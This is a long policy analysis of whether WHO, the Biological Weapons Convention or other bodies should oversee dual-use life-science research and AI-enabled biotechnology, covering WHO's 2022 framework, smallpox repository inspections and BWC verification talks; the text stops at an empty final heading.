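# The World Health Organization as a Possible Overseer of Dual-Use Life Science and AI-Enabled Biotechnology

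## WHO's 2022 framework and its advisory group on dual-use research

Dual-use research has a beneficial purpose but produces knowledge, methods or products that someone could also use to cause harm. In a well-known case from 2001, a team looking for ways to control mice as pests reported that it had accidentally made the mousepox virus more virulent. Mousepox does not infect people, but the result raised concern that the same knowledge might apply to viruses that do.

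Artificial intelligence speeds up work of this kind. AI-enabled biotechnology, meaning biological research and design assisted by AI, uses general-purpose models and biological design tools trained on biological data. In *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a presentation for the research institute RAND Europe, Zakaria (2026) argues that design tools can supply insights that once took years of experiments, and so speed the development of new drugs and vaccines. The same tools might help someone develop a novel pathogen or get around existing countermeasures. The laboratories, companies and model developers involved work across borders, yet no international body oversees the field as a whole, and it is not settled who should.

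Two existing institutions are the obvious candidates for overseeing dual-use research and AI-enabled biotechnology. The World Health Organization (WHO) is the United Nations agency for public health, whose member states meet each year in the World Health Assembly. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is the 1972 treaty that bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons, though it has no means of verifying compliance. Other proposals would give the task to a new agency or a smaller coalition of states. WHO's main contribution so far is its *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022), known as the Framework, together with a group of outside experts who advise on it. Both provide guidance, but oversight would require some power to demand reports, inspect, or stop an activity, which the Framework does not give WHO.

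### From weapons to laboratories

WHO's work on the subject began with chemical and biological weapons. The World Health Assembly adopted a resolution on them in 1969, and a group of WHO consultants reported on their health aspects in 1970. WHO published a second edition of the report in 2004. Its emphasis then moved to the laboratory, with guidance on laboratory biosecurity in 2006 and on responsible life-science research in 2010. The 2010 guidance covered only infectious agents and toxins. Consultations followed in 2012, on H5N1 influenza research, and in 2013, on "dual-use research of concern", the narrower class of work that someone could use to cause harm with little or no modification.

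In 2020 WHO's Science Division held separate talks with science academies, with journal editors and publishers, and with research funders. That year it also set up a foresight function to help member states anticipate new technologies, according to WHO's web page *Ensuring responsible use of life sciences research*. An international panel of experts then identified 15 dual-use issues to watch. Five working groups contributed to the Framework. WHO opened a draft to public comment for three weeks in February 2022 and published the final text that September.

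### What the Framework contains

Biorisk management, WHO's umbrella term, has three pillars: biosafety, laboratory biosecurity and the oversight of dual-use research. Biosafety means measures against accidental exposure to biological agents or their accidental release. Laboratory biosecurity means measures against the theft, loss, misuse or deliberate release of biological materials and related information. WHO counts training, codes of conduct and awareness-raising as oversight, along with legislation, so a country could have "oversight" in WHO's sense even if nobody there had the authority to stop an experiment.

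Treating biosafety, biosecurity and dual-use research together has a practical rationale. Many institutions already have a biosafety committee, and WHO suggests that it could also handle biosecurity and dual-use questions, from the research proposal through to the published paper. This is cheaper than setting up a new body, but it depends on people who know about containment also being able to judge how others might misuse a result.

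Above the pillars stand nine values and principles, which WHO based on its 2021 framework for human genome editing:

- health, safety and security
- responsible stewardship of science
- integrity
- fairness
- openness, transparency, honesty and accountability
- inclusiveness and collaboration
- social justice
- intergenerational justice
- public education, engagement and empowerment

Each value comes with commitments. Under stewardship, a multidisciplinary review should consider whether a project's risks are proportionate to its benefits, whether a less risky project would do as well, and whether to change the design or the publication plan. Under openness, scientists should make their results accessible, except in the rare cases where an assessment finds that wide publication would threaten safety or security. WHO acknowledges that these two commitments can conflict. It does not rank the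 values and asks only that people settle such conflicts through an open and accountable process.

WHO proposes six steps for putting the values into practice. A government or institution collects information on its risks and existing rules, identifies the values and goals at stake, works out who has a role, chooses its tools, implements them, and reviews the result. For a national government, the first step is a long questionnaire that covers topics including whether the country licenses laboratories, whether it keeps an inventory of the dual-use research in its facilities, and whether its rules apply to private companies as well as public institutes.

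The framework provides checklists based on these steps for seven groups: national governments, scientists, research institutions, funding bodies, publishers and editors, civil society, and the private sector. It describes the roles of educators, standard-setting institutions and international organisations but gives them no checklist. WHO encourages anyone without one to write their own, which would include WHO itself as an international organisation.

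An annex applies the approach to seven hypothetical scenarios: gene therapy, neurobiology, DNA synthesis, mutational scanning, a mobile public health laboratory, a gene drive, and an international collaboration on dangerous pathogens. Another annex reviews real cases, including the chemical synthesis of poliovirus DNA and the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus.

### AI and international organisations in the Framework

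WHO published the Framework two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI has a modest place in it as one of several fields, along with chemistry and nanotechnology, that are converging with biology. WHO argues that new risks can arise where these fields meet biology and that existing biorisk rules may miss them, because biorisk management is even rarer in those fields than in biology. This argument was the main advance on the 2010 guidance, and it addresses AI directly.

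The examples are limited, however. WHO notes that someone could misuse AI drug-discovery tools to identify toxic molecules, and cites a 2022 paper by Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos and two colleagues. It also mentions AI-enabled cyberattacks and the automated production of fake text and video. None of the seven scenarios focuses on AI. AI developers have no checklist of their own and would have to look for their duties under "private sector".

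How well the Framework covers AI depends on the kind of model. WHO includes bioinformatics in the life sciences, so a design tool trained on protein or genome data fits easily within the scope. Its developers are doing something close to life-science research, and the stewardship commitments make sense for them. A general-purpose chatbot fits less well. Building one is not health-related research, even if some users later use it for such research, and the Framework addresses risk at each stage of a research project, from the proposal to the published findings. A model that millions of people consult has no equivalent of the project proposal, where a committee could step in.

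WHO briefly assigns international organisations the work of writing guidance, helping countries find information and resources, and encouraging communication. One of its examples is the joint external evaluation, a voluntary review in which outside experts assess a country's capacity to prevent, detect and respond to health risks under the International Health Regulations. These binding WHO rules require states to detect and report health events that could spread across borders. Another example is the declarations that BWC members submit about their biodefence programmes and their BSL-4 laboratories, the maximum-containment facilities for the most dangerous pathogens. WHO also cites Security Council resolution 1540, which binds states but leaves them to pass and enforce laws against the spread of biological weapons to terrorists and other non-state groups. None of these examples gives an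 international body the power to enter a laboratory uninvited or halt a project.

### A DNA order, step by step

In the framework's DNA synthesis scenario, a graduate student and a supervisor study how hosts respond to monkeypox. They plan to put a monkeypox gene into myxoma, a virus that kills rabbits and is not known to infect people, and they agree on safety protocols with the university's biosafety officer. When ordinary cloning fails, they order the DNA from a synthesis company. They choose the cheapest one, which is outside the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members screen their orders. Five years later, another student finds the order in the laboratory's notes, buys more fragments without asking the supervisor, and creates a hybrid virus that is highly infectious in monkeys. This student then considers self-infection to see whether the virus also infects humans.

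In response, WHO asks the original student whether anyone assessed the risks before the work began, whether there is a safer way to reach the same aim, and whose permission an order needs. The supervisor should know who can order DNA or take material from the freezer unnoticed, and where to report a concern. The biosafety officer should ask whether the experiments have changed enough to call for a higher safety level. WHO also asks both students and the supervisor whether the experiments should happen at all, but it leaves the answer to them and sets no threshold at which they must say no.

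The main tool WHO describes for the synthesis company is self-governance. Consortium members compare each order with a database of regulated pathogens and toxins, and a human reviewer examines both the order and the customer if there is a close match. The consortium's protocol covers the monkeypox genome. However, a fifth of the world's providers are not members and have no national duty to screen, according to the consortium's figures. WHO can recommend good practice to these providers but cannot make them join.

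Funders can intervene earlier. WHO suggests that they ask about safety, security and dual-use potential on their application forms, and that they make grants for high-risk work conditional on a plan to manage the risks. The Wellcome Trust and two British research councils already attach such conditions. After a known failure, a funder may also consider reviewing its other grants to the scientists or institution concerned. Funder checks might well have improved the original project, but they would probably have missed the later one, since nobody had approved those experiments.

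WHO holds governments ultimately responsible for setting standards, and the Framework describes several national models. In the United Kingdom, organisations that carry out genetic manipulation must register with the Health and Safety Executive and keep an internal committee that can refuse permission. Canada requires every organisation, however it is funded, to assess the dual-use risks of its research. The United States regulates laboratory biosecurity partly through a list of agents, though WHO warns that lists go out of date quickly. WHO leans towards flexible systems based on risk assessment but leaves the decision to each government. A government that passes no law does not breach the Framework.

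The scenario does not involve AI, but the later student could have used an AI design tool to produce a fragment with a similar function and a less familiar sequence. Screening compares orders with known sequences, so the match would be weaker and might not trigger human review. WHO's questions to the student would still apply, but the scenario does not include the developer whose tool made the new step possible.

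The Framework's only provision for referring concerns upwards is under "integrity", where WHO commits scientists to report possibly illegal, unethical or unsafe research to the relevant authorities, including international ones. The commitment names no international authority to receive such reports and sets out no procedure for handling them.

### The limits WHO set

WHO states most of the Framework's limits openly. It is not prescriptive and sets no specific standards, because countries differ in their resources, regulation and tolerance for risk. That is a fair reason, and the lack of standards probably made the text easier for very different governments to accept, but it also means that nobody can be in breach of it. The Framework covers health-related research in the life sciences, including neuroscience and gene drives, but not the response to disease outbreaks.

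WHO also wrote that the governance of biorisks "cannot be under the sole responsibility of one international body". This rules out only a sole overseer, so it is of limited use to opponents of WHO oversight. WHO could still oversee civilian laboratories while the BWC dealt with weapons.

WHO called the Framework a living document and promised to evaluate the evidence about three to five years after publication, covering the governance of dual-use research, new developments in science and the experience of users. That window opened in September 2025 and closes in September 2027. WHO did not mention an evaluation in its February 2026 guidance on the Framework. Given how much AI has changed since 2022, the review is a natural time to give AI developers their own checklist and scenario.

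### The Advisory Group

In 2023 WHO called for experts to join a new technical group (the Advisory Group) that would advise it on dual-use research and responsible life science. The InterAcademy Partnership (IAP) of science academies circulated the call, which describes the group's task as advising on the activities of WHO's secretariat. The advice is for WHO, though governments may also benefit from it.

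WHO's web page *Technical Advisory Group on the Responsible Use of the Life Sciences* sets out the group's mandate in four parts. The group makes recommendations to WHO on the scientific, technical and strategic aspects of biorisks and dual-use research. It identifies gaps and proposes priorities. It advises on WHO's project to put the Framework into practice. It also advises, "upon request by WHO", on a reporting mechanism for biorisks and dual-use research. This last function comes closest to oversight, since most oversight systems begin with a duty to report. But the group cannot take it up on its own initiative, and its role is limited to advising on the mechanism.

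WHO appointed 20 members for two-year terms. They serve in a personal capacity, may not take instructions from any government, and must declare their interests. WHO can end an appointment at any time. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, a co-author of the 2022 paper on AI drug discovery, was the first chair, and Donald Ibe Ofili of Nigeria's Medical Laboratory Science Council is vice chair. Other members include the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, Anita Cicero of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and Leifan Wang, who teaches international law at Tianjin University. Several members, including Lentzos and Cicero, had also worked on the Framework, so the group is partly advising on its own members' work. WHO named AI among the fields of expertise it wanted, but it lists no member with a post at an AI company or AI research institute.

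The group first met in January 2024, and WHO has published reports of five meetings, the latest held in January 2025. The report of the June 2024 meeting (WHO, 2024) lists four subgroups: science and technology advances, operationalising biorisk management, capacity building with education and training, and oversight support. AI fits best in the science and technology subgroup. According to the agenda, the subgroups gave their updates at that meeting in a closed session. *Building Trust Through Transparency in Biorisk Management* (Madad and Lentzos, 2024), published the month before the meeting, called transparency key to the whole framework of responsible research, though Madad and Lentzos were writing for themselves and not for the group.

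WHO has a separate advisory group on what it calls the Health-Security Interface, where the work of health ministries overlaps with that of police, armed forces and other security bodies.

### Training and tools since 2022

Most of what WHO has produced since the Framework is educational. An online course on the WHO Academy platform takes about three hours, requires no prior knowledge and is available in several languages, according to IAP's *New WHO Online Course on Dual-Use Research*. It uses case studies and is open to researchers, policymakers, funders and companies. WHO has also piloted the Framework in Uganda and held briefings, including a December 2024 online meeting for 66 laboratory scientists and experts, described in WHO's *Harnessing innovation and fostering responsible use of life sciences* (2025). WHO reported in 2022 that many life scientists had no biosecurity training and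 did not know about the BWC, and education addresses that gap. A course can help scientists notice a risk, but it doesn't stop those who notice it and continue anyway.

AI came up more directly in September 2025, when WHO met representatives of major journal publishers, editors and a preprint publisher. They compared their methods for catching risky papers, such as author declarations, expert review and procedures for escalating hard cases. The meeting report, *Governance of dual-use research*, lists AI among the difficulties, along with differing definitions of dual-use research and researchers' lack of awareness. The participants wanted more consistent assessment, more expertise in new fields and better management of sensitive data and code, which matters for AI because developers can train models on biological data published in journals. But an author rejected by one journal can try to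 publish elsewhere, which the report acknowledges is a weakness.

In February 2026, WHO published *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research*, a supplement written with the Advisory Group's help for users whom the Framework had served less well. Its seven questions cover governments, laboratory leaders, research institutions, biodefence scientists, publishers, private companies, and the public and young people. None of the answers mentions AI. In the answer on biodefence, WHO writes that the Framework does not explicitly refer to biodefence research. This is slightly inaccurate, because the 2022 text names biodefence laboratories among the places where risks can emerge.

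The same document mentions a Biorisk Implementation and Evaluation Tool (BRIET), which WHO intends governments to use with the course and the scenarios when they strengthen their laws and guidelines. In February 2026, more than three years after the Framework appeared, WHO still listed the tool as forthcoming.

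## The case for giving WHO the oversight role

People who want a stronger WHO mostly point to the risks from laboratories. More laboratories now handle dangerous pathogens, an accident in one country can infect people in many others, and no international body is responsible for checking these laboratories. The broadest demand came from a COVID-19 commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet*. *The Lancet Commission on lessons for the future* (2022) counted poor enforcement of biosafety rules among the failures before the pandemic, because it raised the possibility of a laboratory-related outbreak. ABC 17 News reported that the commission wanted WHO to have regulatory power, including the authority to inspect facilities that manipulate dangerous pathogens. WHO replied that it agreed with the focus on biosafety and pointed to its biosafety advisory group, its laboratory manual and the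 Framework, all of which provide guidance rather than the oversight the commission had asked for.

### Accident reports and laboratory assessments

Adejare Atanda's *The Pandemic Accord's Dangerous Blind Spot* (2025), a commentary for RAND, sets out a more detailed plan. Atanda, an infectious disease epidemiologist, wrote it shortly after the World Health Assembly adopted a pandemic agreement, and objected that the agreement barely acknowledged laboratory accidents. The plan covers laboratories but not AI.

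Atanda would have WHO collect information on the world's BSL-4 laboratories. States have no binding duty to report these laboratories to any international body. BWC members can list theirs in yearly declarations, but only nine of the 22 countries that did so in 2022 made their declarations public. Atanda thinks WHO suits the task because it can obtain pledges from its 194 member states. If governments won't agree to that, Atanda would expand the existing Cooperative Threat Reduction programmes, which deal with bioweapons, so the plan depends less on WHO than it first appears.

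Governments would also have to report laboratory accidents, under a rule modelled on the International Health Regulations. The Regulations would rarely require a state to report a needlestick injury that infects nobody, but a rule like Atanda's could make the accident itself reportable, before anyone knows whether it has started an outbreak. Such reports would fill a gap in the evidence, since Williams, Lewis and colleagues, in *Biosafety and Biosecurity*, found few data on how often laboratory accidents happen or how much harm they do. But WHO would depend on governments to report accidents, and a government that reported honestly might look more careless than one that reported nothing.

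Atanda's third measure is a voluntary assessment of laboratories every other year, modelled on the joint external evaluation. Laos recently volunteered for its second such evaluation, according to WHO's *Joint external evaluation of the International Health Regulations (2005) core capacities* (2025). The laboratory assessments would probably find plenty to improve, because Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues noted in *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* (2021) that the existing evaluations had identified inadequate biosecurity capacity and policies in the vast majority of countries. However, laboratories would not be assessed if their governments did not volunteer.

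The World Health Assembly would have to adopt both the reporting duty and the assessments. Even then, a register of BSL-4 laboratories would miss many of the places where accidents happen. *Measures to strengthen international biosafety and biosecurity practices* (Decroly, Berche and colleagues, 2026) describes several escapes of the SARS virus from BSL-3 laboratories, one containment level lower, and only one from a BSL-4 laboratory.

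Extending the plan to AI-enabled biotechnology would take little more than adding a question to a form about whether AI was used in the design. Few people ask this now. *Governing synthetic biology and artificial intelligence (AI) convergence* (2026), a review of biosafety rules in selected African countries, found none that explicitly required scientists to disclose AI-assisted design.

### An international check on ISO 35001

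In 2022, Filippa Lentzos, Gregory Koblentz and Joseph Rodgers argued for an international institution that would register BSL-4 laboratories and oversee extremely high-risk research. Lentzos later became the Advisory Group's first chair. They counted about 60 BSL-4 laboratories in 23 countries, only five of which had policies on dual-use research. They thought a relatively easy first step would be for these laboratories, and any others that make potential pandemic pathogens more dangerous, to adopt ISO 35001.

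ISO 35001 is a voluntary standard for biorisk management that the International Organization for Standardization published in 2019. It covers leadership, planning, support, daily operation, performance evaluation and the correction of problems. Because it is a management standard, a laboratory could comply with it and still run an experiment that other scientists consider too dangerous.

A third party has to confirm that a laboratory complies. A national regulator could do this, but other countries might not trust one with a poor record of transparency. Lentzos and her co-authors therefore suggested either expanding an existing international group of national biosafety and biosecurity regulators or making WHO directly responsible, much as it already is for inspecting the two laboratories that hold smallpox virus. Koblentz and Lentzos later proposed a "minilateral" approach in Think Global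 Health, so they are not committed to WHO alone.

Uptake of the standard is poor. According to Atanda, none of the dozens of laboratories that Lentzos and Koblentz mapped had signed up to it. Decroly and colleagues write that the standard offers little guidance on quantifying risk or on how well different safety measures work.

Another objection to international standards is that laboratories work in very different conditions. Chatham House, in *Documenting and reporting laboratory safety and security breaches*, gives the example of foot-and-mouth disease. An outbreak in Britain would severely damage trade, so British laboratories need stricter containment for the virus than laboratories in a country where the disease is endemic. ISO 35001 can accommodate such differences better than a fixed list of rules because it concerns how a laboratory manages its risks, but an inspector then has to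 judge whether the laboratory has assessed those risks properly.

### The smallpox precedent

WHO's control of smallpox research is the best evidence that it can do more than advise. After leading the campaign that eradicated the disease, WHO asked laboratories to destroy their samples or transfer them to approved centres. By 1984 only two official collections remained, one at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and one in Moscow. *Global Governance of "Contentious" Science* (Tucker and Okutani, 2004) describes how the World Health Assembly let both countries keep the virus temporarily in 1999, on condition that research took place only "with the agreement and under the control of WHO".

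A committee of scientists from every WHO region decided which kinds of research needed the live virus. Five specialists, including one from each repository, reviewed proposals before they went to national funders. The committee rejected a broad drug-development programme because it would have run past the deadline for destroying the virus. It also sent back a plan to speed up drug screening by inserting a fluorescent marker gene. This is much closer to oversight than anything in the Framework, because scientists needed an international body's agreement.

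The inspections are based on a separate Assembly resolution from 2007. Independent experts visit each repository every two years, according to WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections*. They usually come during the laboratory's annual maintenance shutdown, when they can enter areas that are hard to reach while staff are handling live virus. WHO publishes the reports after removing sensitive details.

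WHO (2018) described a five-day visit to the CDC in May 2017. Two inspectors entered the long-term storage area, and two representatives of the Russian repository attended as observers. The team examined inventories, incident reports and video of a sample transfer. It found training records without the trainers' signatures, and it never received the fumigation protocol it requested for the isolation hospital. Nothing required immediate correction, but WHO asked the CDC for an action plan within 30 days.

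An ISO 35001 check would have to go further than this inspection did. The laboratory was shut, so the inspectors saw nobody at work. They used a European biorisk standard to organise the visit but did not assess whether the CDC conformed to it. WHO also stated that the report placed no responsibility on WHO and that safety remained the CDC's job.

Inspections have also fallen behind their two-year timetable. WHO lists no inspection of the Russian repository, at the Vector research centre in Siberia, between February 2019 and October 2023. Visits have since resumed. WHO (2026) reported that the latest, to the CDC in April and May 2026, found no issues requiring immediate correction. That visit went ahead despite the loss of US government funding for WHO, which suggests that technical access can continue when political relations are poor.

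WHO has had more trouble getting states to act on its committee's advice. In 2002 the smallpox committee agreed that the CDC should destroy a set of hybrid viruses that a British virologist had created decades earlier. US officials refused because they feared that doing so would lead to pressure to destroy more of the collection each year. David Heymann of WHO told Tucker and Okutani that the organisation had no way to enforce the recommendation. Russia had already broken WHO's rules in 1994, when it secretly moved its collection from Moscow to Siberia and told WHO afterwards. The committee also sees only the research that states declare, so it would miss a secret programme.

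### From two repositories to thousands of laboratories

Smallpox was an unusually easy case. Eradication gave WHO a special authority over the virus, and the United States and Russia had a reason to cooperate because the Assembly would not have let them keep their stocks without WHO's supervision. Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium still exist in nature, and a laboratory studying them does not need WHO's permission and has little to gain by asking for it. Tucker and Okutani thought it unlikely that WHO could readily extend its authority to other dangerous pathogens, with polio the main exception. They still wanted governments to explore a broader system built on the smallpox arrangements.

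The workload would grow too. Inspecting the two smallpox repositories every two years means one inspection a year, while inspecting 60 BSL-4 laboratories on the same schedule would mean 30. That seems achievable with enough money, though in 2004 the smallpox committee had no full-time WHO staff and relied on a Swiss donation for its meetings. Covering lower containment levels would be much harder. For poliovirus alone, Tucker and Okutani report that many thousands of laboratories held samples containing the virus.

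Software fits the precedent even less well. An inspector can compare the vials in a freezer with an inventory, but nobody keeps an inventory of every copy of a model that anyone can download. The policy institute Pacific Forum points out that people can obtain, modify and share open-source models under pseudonyms. The comparison works better for closed models, which developers keep on servers they control. WHO could in principle inspect the safeguards on those models much as it inspects the smallpox repositories. But the companies would need a reason to let it in, as the United States and Russia had.

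### Why a health agency

Atanda's point about membership has some force, because if a rule covers only a few countries, risky work can move to others. WHO also works with health ministries and scientists around the world. Tucker and Okutani believed that the smallpox committee's wide geographical membership had made its research programme more legitimate. They also valued its division of labour, in which governments set the overall direction and scientists judged the experiments.

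A health agency can deal with accidents and attacks together. *Strengthening Biorisk Management Capacities in Burkina Faso* explains that the checklist for the International Health Regulations already includes measures against both accidental exposure and the theft or misuse of pathogens. Many solutions, such as a locked freezer with a reliable inventory, help with both problems. An arms-control body, by contrast, looks mainly for forbidden weapons, which most laboratory accidents don't involve.

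WHO may also attract less suspicion. Tucker and Okutani argued that its reputation for political neutrality lets its officials enter sensitive facilities that would turn away representatives of foreign governments. An inspector can ask about air filters without accusing anyone of making weapons. This argument is persuasive for routine safety visits, but less so after a suspected leak, when a government may have something to hide. The long dispute over the origin of COVID-19 suggests that a health question can become as political as a weapons question.

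### Support for WHO without new powers

People can support WHO's work without wanting it to inspect laboratories. The 2026 perspective by Decroly and colleagues does not ask for WHO to have inspection powers, though its authors have good reason to take the organization seriously. Five of them (Ali Asy, Maria Espona, Diah Iskandriati, Dana Perkins and Zabta Khan Shinwari) are members of the Advisory Group, and WHO's *Technical Advisory Group on Biosafety (TAG-B)* lists two more as members of that separate group. The perspective's 20 authors come from 13 countries and wrote in a personal capacity, according to EBSA's online summary, *Measures to strengthen international biosafety and biosecurity practices*.

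They want governments to support WHO's biorisk work and the international group of regulators, and they warn that the loss of US funding will weaken laboratory safety in poorer countries. Most of their demands are directed at funders and journals. They say funders should make grants conditional on proper biorisk management, and journals should reject work done without adequate precautions, even if it broke no national rule. Both could use MIHCLE, a new standard for reporting experiments in BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories. Its ten sections cover matters such as the type of work and the safety measures.

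The perspective also calls for a secure platform for sharing information about accidents and near misses, which an international laboratory project called INTERCEPTOR has begun to develop. A "biological black box" would store each laboratory's risk assessments and pathogen sequences so investigators could reconstruct an accident. These measures could start without a treaty. But pressure from funders and journals would not reach a company that pays for its own research and publishes nothing. The perspective mentions AI only in a brief remark that computational methods make it easier to construct hybrid viruses.

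### The thin case for WHO oversight of AI

AI strengthens the premise that accidents need more attention. In *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Sudarshan and Hersman (2026) argue that AI will increase the volume and speed of biological work and bring in more people, including hobbyists and workers in under-resourced laboratories with little biosafety capacity. More ambitious experiments by less experienced people could lead to more accidents.

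Their priority measures do not depend on WHO. They propose a registry of AI-related incidents and near misses, building on existing systems such as the US Federal Select Agent Program. They also want physical containment standards for automated laboratories, with conditions for stopping an experiment. A third proposal would require users to show biosafety certificates or assurances before accessing AI models with high-risk biological capabilities. WHO could have a role in this one, since developers would need certificates they could trust from many countries, and a WHO check against ISO 35001 might provide them. WHO would then influence access to a model without having any power over its developer.

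Very few analysts propose that WHO oversee AI tools directly. Participants in a workshop described in RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* came closest when they proposed finding focal points for collaboration through organisations such as WHO and UN institutes. They also wanted flexible "coalitions of the willing". A focal point can bring developers and health officials together, but it cannot inspect a model or delay its release.

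Others draw on WHO's work but look to other institutions. The Global Health Security Agenda's *Statement on Importance of Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) cites the Framework but supports a separate international "AI-Bio Forum" to develop safeguards for models. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) treats the International Health Regulations as a possible model for AI rules, which is different from asking WHO to enforce those rules. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) turns to a UN biorisk working group and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons for coordination on AI-related biological and chemical risks. The Microbiologist reported that WHO's updated laboratory biosecurity guidance covers risks from AI, but the guidance advises laboratories and their regulators.

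Even some experts close to WHO would begin with national governments. Anita Cicero, an Advisory Group member, and her co-authors argued that governments should focus on advanced biological models that could pose high-consequence threats, whether or not they were publicly funded. Her colleague Tom Inglesby, quoted in Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024), said that the United States and other leading countries should set up their own systems, with international harmonisation as the eventual aim.

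## The case for the Biological Weapons Convention, a new agency or a smaller coalition

The case for looking beyond WHO usually starts with deliberate misuse. A health agency mostly deals with laboratories that want to be safe, but a state or terrorist group making a weapon will try to hide it. In *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Patrick and Barton (2024) expect WHO to help lead the response to any serious biological event. But they think its comparative advantage lies in investigating natural outbreaks rather than the use of weapons.

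This point applies only to investigations after a suspected attack. An organisation unsuited to those might still be good at checking freezers and training records in civilian laboratories. A deliberate outbreak can also look natural at first, so WHO may already be investigating one before anybody calls it an attack.

### A ban based on purpose

The BWC's main attraction is its scope. It bans any biological agent or toxin held without a peaceful purpose, and the equipment for delivering it, rather than listing specific pathogens. A laboratory may grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but not for an attack. The ban also covers a virus that nobody has seen before, which a list would miss until somebody updated it.

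The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, published two papers in November 2025 that differ on whether this scope is wide enough. *The INTENT Framework* (2025) argues that the treaty already covers gene drives, automated laboratories and AI-designed pathogens, because coverage depends on the purpose for which someone uses a technology. *Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025) also values the broad definition but considers it too focused on diseases of humans, animals and plants, and proposes adding damage to infrastructure and "cyber-biothreats". The disagreement matters for cases such as a microbe designed to corrode pipes, but an AI-designed virus that makes people ill would be a biological weapon under either reading.

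The BWC is harder to apply to the AI tool used to design the virus than to the virus itself. A company that releases a protein-design model for medical research has a peaceful purpose, even if a later user does not. The treaty also binds governments, while many AI developers are private companies. Article IV requires each member to take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent biological weapons, and a government could base rules for AI developers on it. But the treaty does not specify those rules, so each government decides which tools to restrict.

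### What the BWC lacks

The treaty's reliance on purpose makes it hard to enforce, because inspectors can't observe purpose. Patrick and Barton imagine inspectors visiting a BSL-4 laboratory in Belarus and finding scientists engineering a deadly strain of a tick-borne virus. The lead scientist says the work is for a vaccine. That may well be true, but the virus and equipment would look much the same if it were false. Nuclear and chemical weapons programmes are easier to inspect. A nuclear programme needs fissile material and large plants, and a chemical one produces agents in bulk, many of which have no legitimate use. A biological programme can fit into far less space.

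In 1994, BWC members began negotiating a protocol that would have required states to declare dual-use facilities, accept routine visits to them, and admit investigators at short notice when another member suspected a violation. The administration of US President George W. Bush rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not deter determined violators but would hamper legitimate research, help commercial spies and undermine US sovereignty. The talks stopped, and verification did not return to the agenda until 2022.

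The convention's members rely on yearly declarations, which cover laboratories, vaccine plants and disease outbreaks. Nobody checks whether the declarations are accurate. Participation has improved, and the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025) reports a record 113 declarations in one year, from a membership of 189.

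A member that suspects another of cheating can ask the UN Security Council to investigate. The United States believes that Russia has a secret biological weapons programme, but Russia can veto the Council's resolutions, so this route is least likely to work in the case other states would most want investigated. The UN Secretary-General can also send experts to investigate an alleged attack. According to Patrick and Barton, the Secretary-General has done so three times for chemical weapons but never for biological ones. NTI has proposed a Joint Assessment Mechanism in the Secretary-General's office to deal with biological incidents.

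The BWC also has very little money. Its budget was $2.1 million in 2023, and two-thirds of its members paid less than $1,000 each a year. It has no organisation to implement it, only the support unit in Geneva, which members agreed in 2022 to enlarge from three staff to four. The *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) lists five of the unit's officers and an intern, so it may have grown a little since. By comparison, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has a budget of about €83 million for 2026 (OPCW, 2025). Verification accounts for €33 million of that, more than 15 times the BWC's 2023 budget. A few rich governments could easily close the gap, but extra staff would still have no legal right to inspect anything.

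Richard Guthrie, who has reported on BWC meetings since 2006, gives the best reply to these complaints in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Biological weapons have not spread as many commentators feared 50 years ago, and Guthrie gives the BWC much of the credit. It is hard to know how much it deserves, since Patrick and Barton also credit the revulsion that such weapons provoke and the belief that they have little military use. The treaty also did not stop the Soviet Union from running an illegal weapons plant in Sverdlovsk, where leaked anthrax killed 70 residents in 1979, four years after the BWC came into force. If AI makes biological weapons more precise, and so more useful to armies, the treaty would have to do more to prevent their spread than it has so far.

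### The talks in Geneva

The 2022 review conference set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. Its mandate includes verification and possible legally binding measures. Members hoped the group would finish by the end of 2025, but it failed to adopt its report that December. As Guthrie noted at the time, this removed much of the pressure to hold a substantive annual meeting the following week. That meeting closed on the first of its three scheduled days without agreeing on its programme of work or its rules of procedure.

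By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed at least informally on 93.5% of the draft report. This figure overstates their progress, because agreement on any paragraph can lapse if members do not accept the whole report. On the session's first day, several delegations refused to confirm text they had already accepted in informal consultations. Delegates also had not settled how far the new bodies should work by consensus, or what the annual meetings should decide. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes transfer controls as another deeply contested subject. Exporting countries want to keep the right to refuse sales of sensitive equipment and materials, while some importing countries want the right to challenge a refusal.

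Because the group works by consensus, one delegation can block the report. CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two countries that objected in recent sessions to a direction most others broadly supported. In August, the United States also questioned references to legally binding verification and resisted letting donors that are not BWC members contribute to a fund for international cooperation.

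The report's section on verification is modest, since the compromise that delegates reached in August concerned the topics that a further working group might discuss. If members adopt the report, there will be more talks about verification, but the convention will still have no inspectors. The more concrete gains would be two new mechanisms, one to review science and technology and the other to organise international cooperation and assistance.

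The working group's last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026 and was due to end on 11 December. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres reminded delegates that the treaty had no permanent scientific body and no way to verify compliance. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* adds that he urged them to agree that week so that the 2027 review conference could act on the report. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned in August that the whole process risked "imploding" without an agreement. Some delegates were already wondering whether another forum would do better. As an alternative, CBW Events suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons but not their possession.

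### A rehearsal in Trieste

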